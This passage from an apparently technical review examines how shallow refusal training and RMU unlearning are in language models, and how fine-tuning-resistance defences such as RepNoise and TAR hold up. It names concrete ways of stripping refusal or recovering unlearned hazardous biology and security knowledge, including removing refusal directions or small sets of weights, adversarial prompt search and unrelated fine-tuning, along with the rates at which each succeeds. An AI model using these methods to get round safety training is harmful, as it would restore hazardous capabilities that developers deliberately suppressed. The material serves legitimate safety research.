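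Wei and colleagues counted every response without a typical refusal phrase as compliance, so nonsense would have counted too. They also tested only two sizes of Llama-2-chat. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) applied the 2024 method to Llama 3.1 and two Qwen2.5 models and scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how willing and specific it was. The models averaged 0.66 to 0.69 with the refusal weights removed. Unedited, they scored about 0.1 or less on a similar set of requests. The main result therefore holds on newer models and by a stricter measure.

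In newer work, Orgad and colleagues also kept the sign of the importance score, which shows whether a weight promotes or suppresses a harmful answer, and removed only the weights that suppress it most. This set was about 2,600 times smaller than the one from the 2024 method, but removing it disabled refusal about as well. On Llama 3.1, the two sets overlapped by 0.02%. If removing either of two nearly separate sets stops refusal, neither is the only place where the model stores it. A figure such as 3% is therefore only an upper limit on how much one has to remove, and a better search can lower it.

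Removing refusal weights can also make a model worse at explaining why a request is harmful. After the larger edit, one Qwen model could still write fluently about harm, but its reasons were wrong. It objected to a request about pirating software because the phrase "pirate software" was ambiguous. Some of the removed weights evidently helped the model reason about harm.

Other searches have found sets of different sizes. *How Fragile Is On-Device Language Model Safety?* (2026) returned to the 7-billion-weight Llama-2-chat and reduced the set to 0.19% of the weights, but removing those weights made the model comply with only 53% of harmful requests. Liang, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing*, cite studies that put the share below 1% but disagree about whether the important weights are in the attention or the feed-forward parts. In their own experiments,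 they picked out the neurons whose activations differ most between harmful and harmless requests. This method doesn't measure how much the weights changed or what happens when the neurons are removed. The neurons they found for English overlapped considerably with those for other widely used languages, but much less with those for languages that have little training data. A set of "safety neurons" found with English prompts may therefore miss much of what the model uses in those languages.

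Some developers now see refusal's dependence on a small part of the network as a defect to repair. *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) proposes repeatedly removing the neurons that refusal relies on and retraining the model to refuse without them, so that refusal comes to depend on more of the network. This may help against someone who deletes weights. It may not help against fine-tuning, since Wei and colleagues found that fine-tuning could remove refusal even when the weights most important to it were frozen.

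### One direction or several

Refusal also seems to depend on only a small part of the model's activations. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models. For each model, they took the difference between its average activations on harmful and harmless instructions as a candidate direction for refusal. The models normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful test requests, but they largely stopped refusing when the researchers removed that direction at every layer and token. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests.

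Editing the weights can produce the same result. Preventing a matrix from writing along a fixed direction is a rank-one change, and the same few thousand numbers define the change for every matrix that writes to the residual stream. This result also concerns removing refusal, so it does not show that training changed the models along a single direction. Later work found that more than one direction controls refusal.

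Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, used optimization instead of averaging to find directions that control refusal. In Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models, they found groups of up to five mutually perpendicular directions that each control it. Any combination of these directions with no negative weights also controls refusal, so the directions that work form a cone.

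*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) sorted refusals into 11 categories and computed a direction for each. The cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, though a few pairs were almost perpendicular. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions would have a similarity of about 0.02, so most of the refusal directions overlap considerably but are still distinct. Adding any of them had much the same effect, making the model refuse more harmful requests but also more harmless ones. Removing directions left other components of refusal in place. The paper attributes these results to a common core of features, plus others that shape how the model refuses in each category.

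Models also seem to represent harmfulness separately from refusal. Zhao and colleagues found one direction for harmfulness at the tokens of the request and another for refusal at the tokens just after it, according to a summary in *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages. A jailbreak may suppress the refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful.

Ponkshe and colleagues found no region of activation space specific to harmful prompts, which seems to contradict the findings above. But they compared the directions along which activations vary most, and refusal may account for little of that variation. Arditi and colleagues measured the difference between two averages, which can lie along a direction of low variance and still control what the model does. Even if refusal involves five or eleven directions, that is few compared with the thousands of dimensions available.

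### Few layers

Orgad and colleagues tested directly whether refusal depends on few layers. From the full set of refusal weights, they removed only those in a block of consecutive layers, and they narrowed the block for as long as the effect lasted. In each of their three models, removing the weights from five to seven layers (11–16% of the total) was enough. These layers lay between the middle third and the upper half of the network. Xue and Mirzasoleiman found something similar when adding refusal to models. Updating 16 middle layers was often sufficient, and updating early or late layers worked less well.

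The changes Mukherjee and colleagues measured were spread almost evenly over the whole network, so neither result means that training changes only those layers. Comparing weights before and after training could therefore make refusal look deep even when a removal experiment on the same model makes it look shallow.

### The first few tokens

Safety training can also be shallow in a third sense, by mainly changing the first few tokens of an answer. Qi and colleagues (2024) found this in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, which compared base and safety-trained versions of Gemma and Llama 2. A refusal usually starts with a stock phrase, and even a base model tends to continue refusing after that phrase. Training can therefore achieve a low rate of harmful answers by changing little beyond the first words. But if an answer begins by complying, for whatever reason,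 the safety-trained model is then much more likely to continue complying.

To measure this, one can take a harmful answer and compare the probabilities that two models give to each of its tokens:

δ(t) = log p_before(t) − log p_after(t).

Here p_before(t) is the probability of token t, given everything before it, in the model without safety training, and p_after(t) is the same probability in the model with it. A positive value means training made the token less likely. The comparison captures the combined effect of all the weight changes but doesn't show where in the network they are.

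*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) uses this measure to show that token depth depends on the training method. Between positions 20 and 100 of an unsafe answer, δ averaged 3.3 after the paper's baseline training and 9.0 after training that presented the material in stages, so even the baseline had some effect well past the opening. If the logarithms are natural, a typical unsafe token became about 27 times less likely after the baseline training and about 8,000 times less likely after the staged training.

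*Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) compares a base and a safety-trained Qwen2.5 model on harmful questions and identifies the 50 vocabulary entries whose probabilities differ most. The "few tokens" in its title are these words and word pieces, wherever they occur in an answer. A model could depend on a few such words at any position, so this result doesn't confirm the finding about opening tokens.

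The effects of safety training can also be shallow in a model's answers but not in its activations. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that information about whether an answer is harmful persists in the activations throughout the answer, although it is hard to detect at ordinary tokens. When the tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn are inserted partway through, the activations for harmful and harmless answers become linearly separable, and the model often starts refusing again. Training in these models had produced, or at least left intact, information about harm that the answers no longer reflected.

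### A wrapper over preserved abilities

All three kinds of shallowness fit a more general account of fine-tuning. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and Lubana (2023) used artificial tasks generated by fixed rules, where they could tell which abilities a model had before fine-tuning. They found that fine-tuning rarely altered those abilities. It usually added a minimal transformation on top, which they call a wrapper, that made the abilities seem to have changed. When they trained the models on a task where an old ability was useful, that ability came back after a few training steps. They warn that a developer could accidentally remove a safety wrapper while training a model for something unrelated.

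If refusal is such a wrapper, the network should still contain the answers that a model declines to give, perhaps in a form that a probe can read. Experiments on artificial tasks can't establish this for chat models, which are trained in several ways on far more varied material. The results on refusal directions and refusal weights support it indirectly. When a small removal of either kind stops a model from refusing, the model often gives competent answers, and the removal can't have added the knowledge those answers require.

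There is now evidence that safety training changes a model's underlying mechanisms as well as the wrapper around them. Orgad and colleagues searched for the weights that help a model write harmful answers, as distinct from those that make it refuse. Removing as little as 0.0005–0.001% of all weights (about 40,000 to 80,000 out of 8 billion) sharply reduced harmful answers, even when the model could no longer refuse. These weights were spread widely, and no quarter of the layers in any of the three models contained enough of them to reproduce the effect.

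Orgad and colleagues then followed OLMo 3, a model whose developers published versions from every stage of training. With refusal disabled and the loss of factual accuracy limited to ten points, removing weights of this kind reduced the harmfulness of answers by at most 38.5% in the version after supervised fine-tuning, and by 94.1% in the version after DPO. Something in the later training had apparently concentrated the ability to write harmful answers in fewer weights, separate from those for ordinary use. They acknowledge that only a controlled experiment could show whether safety training or simply more training was responsible. Removing the weights also did not erase the knowledge, since a little fine-tuning on harmful examples largely restored the answers.

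The same method failed on factual knowledge. Trying to remove the weights behind answers to trivia questions made factual accuracy and the ability to write harmful answers fall at roughly the same rate. The facts seemed to depend on weights that the model also uses for much else. A defence that removed hazardous facts would therefore probably have to change more of the network than refusal requires, or do more damage to the model's other abilities.

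## How does RMU disrupt a model's activations?

RMU trains a model to add one large, fixed vector to its residual stream when it processes hazardous text. The vector overwhelms the other activations, so the later layers produce nonsense. The training changes a few weight matrices early in the network. Most of the evidence suggests that the hazardous knowledge is still in the model. It would be surprising if such a small edit removed it, since facts seem to depend on weights that the model also uses for many other things.

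### The two terms of the loss

The loss that RMU minimizes has two terms, and both measure activations at a single chosen layer. On text from the forget set, Li and colleagues take the average over tokens of

‖h(t) − c·u‖²,

where h(t) is the activation vector for token t in the model being trained, u is a random vector of length 1, and c is a number that sets how long the target is. The developer draws u once and keeps it fixed, so this forget term pulls every token towards the same point, whatever the token means. On ordinary text, the retain term is the average of

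‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖²,

where h₀(t) is the original model's activation for the same token. The full loss is the forget term plus α times the retain term, and α sets how much weight the developer gives to leaving ordinary text alone.

Neither term involves the model's output, so RMU does not train the model to refuse or to answer wrongly. Li and colleagues chose this target because their experiments suggested that longer activation vectors in early layers are hard for later layers to process.

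"The WMDP Benchmark" reports that it is enough to measure the loss at one layer and train only that layer and the two before it. In Zephyr-7B, these are layers 5 to 7. In each of them, the released code changes only the matrix that determines what the feed-forward neurons write to the residual stream. The three matrices hold about 2.4% of the model's weights, and the weights after layer 7 don't change.

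The forget set consisted of biology papers and GitHub documents on security, and training alternated between the two. Li and colleagues had collected harmless biology and security texts for the retain set, but they used Wikipedia articles instead because RMU worked better when the retain set had little in common with the forget set. Zephyr's score fell from 63.7% to 31.2% on the WMDP biology questions and from 44.0% to 28.2% on computer security, while its MMLU score fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. (Zephyr's starting scores vary by a point or two between papers.) However, the model also lost introductory knowledge of virology and computer security, which MMLU tests and RMU was supposed to preserve.

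### A small signal under a large vector

A toy example with invented numbers shows how an added vector can hide knowledge without removing it. Suppose the useful signal in a token's activations, meaning everything the later layers need for the answer, has length 10, and RMU adds a vector of length 300 at right angles to it. Only the ratio of the two lengths matters. The combined vector has length √(10² + 300²), or about 300.2.

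Before each attention or feed-forward part, a transformer normalizes the vector, rescaling it to a standard length, say 10. In the original model, the next part receives the signal at the full length of 10. In the defended model, it receives the signal at length 0.33, a thirtieth of its usual strength, plus an added vector of length 9.99, so the later layers respond almost entirely to the added vector. If someone projects out the added direction before the normalization, only the signal remains, and normalization restores it to length 10.

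In practice, researchers have to estimate the direction. If the estimate is off by only two degrees, 300 × sin 2°, or about 10.5, of the added vector remains after the projection. This remainder is slightly larger than the signal, and it causes the signal to reach the next part at a length of 6.9 instead of 10. The signal may also partly overlap with the added direction. If 6 of its 10 units lie along that direction, the projection removes them and leaves a length of 8. Either problem would make ablation recover less than the model still contains.

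Training might leave the signal in place because removing it reduces the forget term very little. In the same example, the squared distance from the target starts at 10² + 300² = 90,100. Adding the vector reduces this to 10² = 100, which eliminates 99.9% of the forget term. A perfectly trained model would also remove the signal, leaving exactly c·u at every hazardous token, but this would eliminate only the remaining 0.1%.

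### Where the vector appears

The 2024 research note that got an RMU model to describe ARM processors again compared the original Zephyr-7B with the defended version on a handful of hazardous prompts. At the last token of each prompt, the two models' activations diverged sharply at the start of layer 8, immediately after the trained layers. The length of the defended model's activations also jumped there. Both observations are consistent with RMU adding a large vector on hazardous text and changing little elsewhere.

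Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, looked at where in a prompt the disturbance begins, using a multiple-choice question about what might happen if a virulence factor passed from one microbe to another. After layer 7, the activations looked normal up to the 23rd token, "vir", the start of "virulence". From there on, nearly all tokens had activations pointing in almost the same direction, with cosine similarities above 0.8. The exceptions were mostly tokens that mark the structure of the chat. The original model showed no such pattern.

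Individual words seem to trigger the disruption, rather than the purpose of the question. When the researchers asked the defended model how to protect oneself from bacteria, it began with sensible advice about washing hands, then misspelled "sanitizer" and ended in fragments. They suspect a feedback loop in which each mildly hazardous word the model writes adds more of the vector. Supplying the beginning of a correct answer did not help the model continue it. RMU's effect therefore does not depend on the opening words of an answer, whereas the effect of refusal training often does.

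Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, interpret this behaviour as an accidental backdoor. In a backdoor attack, someone plants training examples that teach a model to misbehave whenever it sees a certain trigger. In RMU, the words in the forget set similarly become triggers, and the model learns to respond to them with the fixed vector. A single such word in an otherwise harmless question can disrupt the answer.

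This would explain why Zephyr lost introductory virology along with the hazardous kind. The retain term is supposed to keep harmless text unaffected, but Wikipedia articles on miscellaneous subjects presumably contain few of the triggers, so the model is trained little to ignore them. Dang and colleagues propose adding small random noise to the activations on ordinary text during training, which made models less sensitive to stray forget-set words without weakening the unlearning. Their proof treats the disturbance as small and random, but Łucki and colleagues measured a strong disturbance that pointed the same way at token after token. For RMU, those measurements support the backdoor interpretation better than the proof does.

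### What returns when the vector is removed

RMU uses one vector for biology and another for computer security. In the 2024 note, removing both by directional ablation moved the model's activations most of the way back towards those of the original. The model recovered about 71% of the score it had lost in biology and about 45% in computer security.

Removing the vectors did not restore the original model's answers, however. The original model could name a mutation that makes influenza resistant to a certain drug. The defended model produced little but line breaks, and with the vectors removed it stated fluently that no such mutation was known.

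The researchers concluded that RMU has a shallow component, the added vector, and a deep component, which is whatever keeps the remaining knowledge out of reach once the vector is gone. They suggested that RMU had repurposed neurons. Each neuron in a feed-forward part has an input direction, which determines when it switches on, and an output direction, which determines what it writes to the residual stream. RMU changes only the output directions. A neuron that switches on for virology may once have written something useful about it, but after training it writes the added vector instead. The researchers' preliminary experiments on this idea were inconclusive.

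Even if training did turn these neurons' outputs toward u, their old contributions are lost only if training replaced the old outputs instead of adding to them. Suppose a neuron used to write a vector of length 1, and training adds a component of length 5 along u. The neuron's output now points almost entirely along u, but projecting out u leaves the original vector.

The results of Łucki and colleagues suggest that RMU's effect has little, if any, deep component, at least as measured by test scores. The original Zephyr scored 64.4% in biology and the RMU version 29.9%. Removing a single direction throughout the network raised the score to 54.2%, closing 70% of the gap, which matches the 2024 note. Removing a different direction at each layer raised it to 64.7%, slightly above the original. In computer security, where they used a chat format, the same layer-by-layer intervention raised the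 score from 28.9% to 41.9%, compared with 41.8% for the original. The intervention was the same for every question in a domain, so it could hardly have supplied the answers to more than a thousand different questions.

Their measurements also suggest that one direction was not enough because later layers transform the added vector. By layers 20 and 31, the activations of different tokens were no longer nearly parallel, with a typical similarity of about 0.3. A direction that fits the disturbance at layer 8 may therefore miss much of it in later layers. The 45% figure for computer security was also uncertain. The whole gap there was only about 13 to 16 points, so a one-point error in a score changes the recovered share by 6 to 8 percentage points.

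Łucki and colleagues also restored knowledge by deleting weights. Removing a set of 0.9% of the weights raised the biology score from 29.9% to 54.0%, so those weights must have been interfering with knowledge held elsewhere. In a model trained with DPO to refuse hazardous questions, the corresponding set was 2.4% of the weights. By this measure, RMU's effect depended on an even smaller part of the network than DPO's did.

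In reply to the 2024 note, one of RMU's developers said that the method had a different purpose. The RMU paper had mainly considered closed models that customers can fine-tune through a company's servers. The company can apply unlearning after the customer's training and just before the model goes into use, and the customer never has access to the activations. Li and colleagues say explicitly that unlearning does not address relearning in open models. The reply is a fair defence of the paper, but it doesn't help a developer who wants to publish the weights.

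### Six defended Llama models

In August 2026, a researcher repeated the ablation test on six published versions of Llama 3 8B, each defended by a different method, and added two more tests. Besides RMU, the methods were gradient difference; negative preference optimization (NPO), which makes the unwanted answers less likely; IDK-AP, which teaches the model to reply that it doesn't know; and modified versions of RMU and NPO labeled ILU. The original model scored 73.2% on the biology questions.

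The researcher first tested whether the methods merely make the model refuse, by looking for a refusal direction in each model. Only ILU-RMU had a clean one. Removing it reduced refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 0%, but the biology score did not rise, and the 95% confidence interval ruled out a gain of more than 1.4 points. So in this model, something other than refusal suppresses the hazardous knowledge. The suggestion that RMU might be better described as robust refusal may fit the behaviour, but the mechanism appears to be different. The question is still open for plain RMU, because removing the best available direction only partly reduced its refusals.

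In the second test, the researcher removed the average difference between the original and the defended model's activations, as in the 2024 note. In the third, the researcher fine-tuned each model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic word problems that contains no virology.

| Method | Biology score, defended | After removing a direction | After arithmetic training | MMLU before and after arithmetic training |
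|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.1 | 53.9 | 69.5 | 62.5 → 59.2 |
| ILU-RMU | 34.0 | 57.9 | 57.8 | 65.3 → 59.4 |
| NPO | 26.8 | 56.4 | 49.3 | 54.6 → 52.8 |
| IDK-AP | 35.2 | 42.1 | 40.4 | 47.3 → 41.1 |
| Gradient difference | 26.4 | no confirmed gain | 54.1 | 24.9 → 54.7 |
| NPO-ILU | 27.2 | no confirmed gain | 44.3 | 54.7 → 57.1 |

Removing a direction recovered 57% of the gap for RMU and 61% for ILU-RMU. MMLU scores stayed the same, and removing random directions had no significant effect, so the gains were specific to the forgotten subject. These are the best results from several attempts, so they somewhat overstate how well the method works.

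For RMU, arithmetic training recovered 92% of the gap, so most of the 43% that remained after ablation, which would have counted as deep under the 2024 note, was also recoverable. The small remainder may be unrelated to unlearning, since the same training lowered the model's MMLU score by 3.3 points. The gradient-difference model's MMLU score, however, rose 30 points from chance, so the training seems to have reversed general damage as well as the loss of biology knowledge.

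The researcher then read a sample of the explanations that the models gave for questions they got right only after a direction was removed. The explanation supported the chosen answer in 40% of the sampled cases for RMU and 47% for ILU-RMU. In the other cases, it contradicted the answer, was incoherent, or gave no support for it. NPO's large gain looks especially unconvincing, because the model wrote nonsense whatever the question.

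It would be wrong to multiply the earlier recovery figures by 40%, because some lucky guesses are unavoidable on a four-option test. If a model scores 53.9% by knowing some answers and guessing the rest, it knows about 38.5% of the answers, and nearly three in ten of its correct answers are lucky guesses. The defended models also gave sound explanations only 63% of the time for RMU and 60% for ILU-RMU on questions they answered correctly both before and after the intervention. Compared with that baseline, explanations for the recovered answers were about two thirds as likely to be sound for RMU and nearly four fifths as likely for ILU-RMU.

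With the same discount, RMU's 57% recovery on Llama becomes about 36%. The 71% on Zephyr would become about 45%, though nobody has checked the explanations for that model. These figures are rough. The reported percentages are all consistent with samples of 30 answers, which would put the margin of error on the 40% at about 18 points either way. Łucki and colleagues also found that some prompts restored coherent answers that were often wrong, while others restored the score without restoring coherent text.

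So the benchmark overstates how much usable knowledge an attacker regains by removing a direction. RMU did not necessarily erase the rest, because a model that picks the right option and then argues for it badly still recognizes the answer. RMU may instead have damaged its ability to write about the subject. The researcher read fewer answers from after the arithmetic training and knew which model had written each one, but they showed a similar pattern.

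### Why almost any large vector works

Several papers explain why a displaced activation should lead to wrong answers. In 2025, Dang, Pham and colleagues, in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, argued that RMU lowers the model's confidence in each token. They assume that a well-trained RMU model turns the activation of every hazardous token into c·u + ε, where ε is a small random error. If g stands for the remaining layers and W for the unembedding matrix, the scores for the next token are approximately

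W·g(c·u) + W·J·ε,

where J describes how the output of the remaining layers responds to small changes in their input. The first part is the same for every hazardous prompt. Only the second part varies, and if ε is normally distributed noise, so are the scores.

To test this, Dang and colleagues had the original and defended versions of Zephyr answer 3,260 WMDP questions and recorded the highest score at each of the first 30 tokens. The defended model's scores were generally lower, more tightly clustered and roughly normally distributed. This supports the claim about confidence, but the assumption that ε is only noise is too strong. The ablation results imply that ε still includes the signal, because otherwise removing the added vector would leave nothing to recover.

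The formula explains an early result in RMU's favour. Li and colleagues used an automated search for prompts that would make a model reveal hazardous answers. On the original Yi-34B, a larger model, the search succeeded in fewer than 50 steps, while the defended version still produced gibberish after 2,500. Such a search works by estimating how each change to the prompt would affect the output. If the activations stay close to c·u whatever the prompt, the estimates are near zero and can't guide the search. Łucki and colleagues later adapted the search to RMU, and the prompts it found raised Zephyr's biology score from 29.9% to 53.9%. The original search had failed because it lacked useful estimates, so its failure did not show that the knowledge was missing.

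The right size for c depends on the layer. Dang and colleagues found that the forget term fails to converge when the activations are already longer than the target, which makes RMU less effective in middle and late layers. Their variant, Adaptive RMU, sets the target's length to a multiple of the original activation's length. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) changes the target's direction instead. Each entry of its target vector is +1 or −1, weighted by how important that feature is on the forget text, so the activations shift mainly along selected features.

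The direction itself seems to matter little for forgetting. In *Beyond forgetting*, Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained models towards the target h₀(t) + c·v, the original activation plus a fixed vector v. A model that reached this target exactly would keep its entire original signal. Yet with a random v, Zephyr's combined WMDP score fell from 54.4% to 25.6%, close to chance, while its MMLU score fell from 58.4% to 55.9%. A target that preserves all the information can therefore produce the same benchmark result as one that is supposed to destroy it.

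They also replaced the random vector with a direction associated with truthfulness. The WMDP score still dropped to 28.2%, and accuracy on a multiple-choice test of truthfulness rose from 39.0% to 44.9%. Vectors for sentiment, refusal and other concepts also affected the corresponding behaviour. These side effects appeared on questions outside the forget set, so the retain term evidently does not confine the disturbance to hazardous text. Training the model to remove the component of its activations along a random direction, instead of adding a large vector, left the WMDP score at 50.2%.

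Dang and colleagues prove that a random vector with thousands of dimensions is almost certainly close to perpendicular to any given concept direction, so it is unlikely to have such side effects. The proof assumes that all directions are equally likely, but Li and colleagues draw each entry of u between 0 and 1. All the entries are therefore positive, and u always has a cosine similarity of about 0.87 with the vector whose entries are all equal. The result applies to RMU only for concepts that are nearly perpendicular to that vector.

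### Collapse as an extreme form of independence

In November 2026, a proof clarified what RMU would achieve if training reached its target. Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk (2026), in *Forget What Comes Next*, start from the fact that a model can reproduce a memorized text only if its activations depend on the token that comes next. They measure this dependence with the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC), which is zero exactly when two quantities are statistically independent. For activations Z and next tokens X, they prove that

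HSIC(Z, X) ≤ L² · p · D,

where D is the average squared distance of the activations from c·u, p is the share of the most common token in the batch, and L depends on how the measure is set up. If D is small, the dependence must be small too. In the limit, every activation equals c·u and reveals nothing. Suppose the model should forget that an author's father was a florist and the mother a game developer. If the activations for both parents end up at the same point, the later layers have no way to tell them apart and must give the same answer for each.

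Shkabrii and colleagues also show that D has two parts:

D = ‖m − c·u‖² + average of ‖h − m‖²,

where m is the mean activation. The first part measures how far the mean is from the target, and the second how widely the activations spread around the mean. Only the second affects dependence. Adding the same vector to every activation moves the mean but leaves the differences between activations as they were, and anyone who knows the vector can subtract it. In the toy example, D falls from 90,100 to 100 while the signal remains intact. The guarantee is 99.9% tighter, but the activations depend on the next token as much as before.

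The proof therefore doesn't conflict with the ablation results. It describes a model whose activations have collapsed to a point, and the recovered knowledge is evidence that real RMU models are far from that state. Forgetting also doesn't require collapse. Shkabrii and colleagues propose PINT, a method that minimizes the dependence directly and lets the activations differ as long as the differences carry no information about the next token. A model trained this way could still give the two parents different occupations, such as actor and literature professor, and there would be no single added vector to subtract. But PINT acts on the activations of the final layer, so earlier layers or the weights could still contain the facts even if the dependence in that layer is low.

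## Do defences built to resist fine-tuning change the network more deeply?

RepNoise changes a model's weights in more layers than a simpler defence with the same aim, but only the changes in about the first two thirds of the network seem to matter. The question is largely open for TAR, because no published work seems to measure which layers its training changes. In direct comparisons, acting on more layers has not by itself made a defence harder to undo.

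Both methods are meant to address the same weakness in RMU and refusal training, which leave an attacker little to reverse. If a defence changed how every layer handles harmful text, an attacker might have to reverse much more through fine-tuning.

### How RepNoise works

Rosati and colleagues trained RepNoise on 10,000 harmful questions, each paired with a harmful answer and a refusal. Each training step has four parts:

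1. The program runs the model on the refusals and measures its ordinary prediction error. This is the stability term, and keeping it low keeps the model fluent.
2. It runs the model on the harmful answers and, at every layer, takes the output of the feed-forward part before the layer adds it to the residual stream. It multiplies this output by the unembedding matrix, as the logit lens does, and measures how badly the result predicts the next harmful token. The average error over the layers is the ascent term, which training tries to raise.
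3. It compares the same activations with random draws from a normal distribution. The average difference over the layers is the noise term.
4. It combines the three terms and moves the weights to reduce the total,

ℓ_stability + α·ℓ_noise − β·log(ℓ_ascent).

The logarithm keeps the ascent term from dominating, because raising the error from 10 to 20 reduces the total only as much as raising it from 1 to 2. The second and third parts skip the tokens that the harmful answer and the refusal share, mainly those of the question, because the model must still process questions normally to refuse them.

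The noise term is a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy. If z and z′ are activations, n and n′ are noise samples, and k is a similarity score that is near 1 for close points and near 0 for distant ones, its square is

average k(z, z′) + average k(n, n′) − 2 × average k(z, n).

RepNoise's noise term is zero when the activations and the noise have the same distribution. But a set of activations can look like noise as a whole while each one still identifies its text. Suppose the noise is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the model always produces +1 for one harmful text and −1 for another. Over equal numbers of both texts, the activations match the noise distribution, but each activation still shows which text produced it. The theory behind RepNoise requires the activations to look like noise for each input separately. The implementation compares the noise only with activations pooled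 across inputs, so a low noise term doesn't show that the information is gone.

It is also unclear which term accounts for most of the effect. The paper's equation uses α for the noise term and β for the ascent term, but its algorithm listing swaps them. The main model had α = 1 and β = 0.001, so the noise term was weighted either a thousand times more than the ascent term or a thousand times less.

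### How TAR works

In the biology, chemistry and computer security experiments, Tamirisa and colleagues began the first of TAR's two stages with an unlearning method called Random Mapping. It assigns each token a fixed random vector and trains the model so that, on hazardous text, the residual stream for a token points along that token's vector at every layer. RMU aims for one vector at one layer. If Random Mapping succeeded completely, the direction of an activation would depend only on the token, and the model could no longer use the surrounding words.

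The second stage trains the model against simulated attacks. It uses two nested loops, and one pass of the outer loop goes as follows:

1. The program fine-tunes a copy of the current model on the kind of data an attacker might use, for 64 steps. This is the inner loop.
2. At regular points along the way, it measures how uncertain the attacked copy is about the next token of some other hazardous text. The measure is entropy, which is highest when the model considers every token equally likely.
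3. At each of these points, it works out which way the weights should move to raise the entropy, and it averages the results.
4. On ordinary text, it works out how to keep the prediction error low and the activations close to those the model had after Random Mapping.
5. It discards the attacked copy and applies both corrections to the weights from before the attack.

If θ stands for the weights before the attack and d for the displacement that the attack has caused by a given point, the outer update is

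θ ← θ − η·(λ · average ∇L_TR(θ + d) + ∇L_retain(θ)),

where L_TR is the negative of the entropy, η is the step size and λ sets the weight of tamper resistance. The program calculates the first gradient at the attacked weights but applies it to the weights before the attack. Say an attack moves one weight from 0.50 to 0.58, and at 0.58 the model would be more uncertain if the weight were slightly lower. The update then lowers the weight at 0.50, as if the next attack would again add 0.08. In reality the attack's path depends on where it starts, and TAR ignores this because tracking it through dozens of steps would take too much computation.

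Tamirisa and colleagues chose entropy after a simpler objective, maximizing the attacker's prediction error, failed. With that objective, the error rose sharply in the first few steps of the simulated attack and then fell again. With entropy, it eventually stayed high throughout the simulated attack. In one test against a real attack of 1,000 steps, the attacker's error never fell below 7. (A model that assigns equal probability to all of Llama 3's roughly 128,000 tokens has an error of about 11.8.) But when they repeated such attacks with the data in different orders, the error stayed reliably high for only about 500 steps.

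The simulated attacks may be too short. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) gives an upper limit on how far TAR's kind of update can be from the ideal one. Part of that limit grows with the number of attack steps the defender didn't simulate. Another part, which comes from ignoring how the attack's path depends on its starting point, remains even if the simulated attack is as long as the real one. In the paper's tests on a small Qwen model, the version of TAR that protects refusal did worse than ordinary safety fine-tuning. After one attack, the TAR model gave harmful answers to 91% of the requests in a standard set, compared with 56% for the ordinary safety-tuned model. Tamirisa and colleagues had found only a modest benefit for refusal, so this result is weaker evidence about TAR as a defence for hazardous knowledge.

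### Where RepNoise changes the network

To find out how deeply RepNoise changes the network, Rosati and colleagues applied it to Llama-2-7B-chat and compared it with a simpler defence they call adversarial loss. Adversarial loss keeps the stability and ascent terms but drops the noise term, and it measures the ascent term only at the model's output. Because the defences differ in both respects, the comparison can't show which difference matters.

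One experiment measured, for each layer, the distance between a defended model's weights and those of an undefended copy fine-tuned on harmful answers. The distance was largest in the last layers with adversarial loss and more even across the network with RepNoise.

These distances are hard to interpret because they are measured from an attacked model, so they combine the change the defence made with the change the attack made to the other copy. Suppose the attack moved every layer by 3 units, while the defence moved an early layer by 1 and a late layer by 2, at right angles to the attack. The measured distances would be √(3² + 1²), or about 3.2, and √(3² + 2²), or about 3.6. The profile would look nearly even although the defence had changed the late layer twice as much as the early one. An even profile is therefore weak evidence that RepNoise changes all layers equally. The contrast with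 adversarial loss is more convincing, because both defences are measured from the same model and only RepNoise's profile is even.

The distances also don't measure how far an attacker has to move the defended model's weights. The attack that produced the reference model started from the original weights, and an attack on the defended model could end at different weights.

In a second experiment, Rosati and colleagues tested the layers more directly by repeating the defence with some of them frozen. They attacked each resulting model in three ways and scored the harmfulness of its answers from 0 to 1. Before any attack, the original model scored 0.05.

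| Layers frozen during the defence | Light attack | Attack with more data | More aggressive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence at all | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| None (full RepNoise) | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Last layer only | 0.08 | 0.67 | 0.09 |
| Layers 20 to 31 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Layers 10 to 20 | 0.13 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Layers 0 to 10 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The RepNoise paper concludes that an effective defence needs depth, but the table supports a narrower claim, that RepNoise has to change the early layers and, against stronger attacks, the middle ones as well. The last twelve layers could stay unchanged with almost no loss of protection, so resistance didn't require changes throughout the network. Changing an early layer also alters the input to every later layer, so RepNoise can disturb activations throughout the network without changing the weights in every layer.

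Nor can an early location be enough for resistance, since RMU's edits are also in early layers and fine-tuning reverses them easily.

Oddly, freezing only the last layer ruined the defence against the attack with more data (0.67), but freezing the last twelve layers did not (0.13). Chance is the most likely explanation, because RepNoise is very sensitive to the random seed used in training. With one seed, the defence held through three passes over the attack data, while with another it failed within a single pass. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, attacked the published RepNoise model five times at each of three strengths, changing only the order of the data. At two of the strengths, the worst of the five runs left the model about as harmful as an undefended one. Each row of the table probably describes a single trained model,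 so differences between cells may mean little. The bottom row is more trustworthy because the defence failed against all three attacks, but it could also reflect one unlucky training run.

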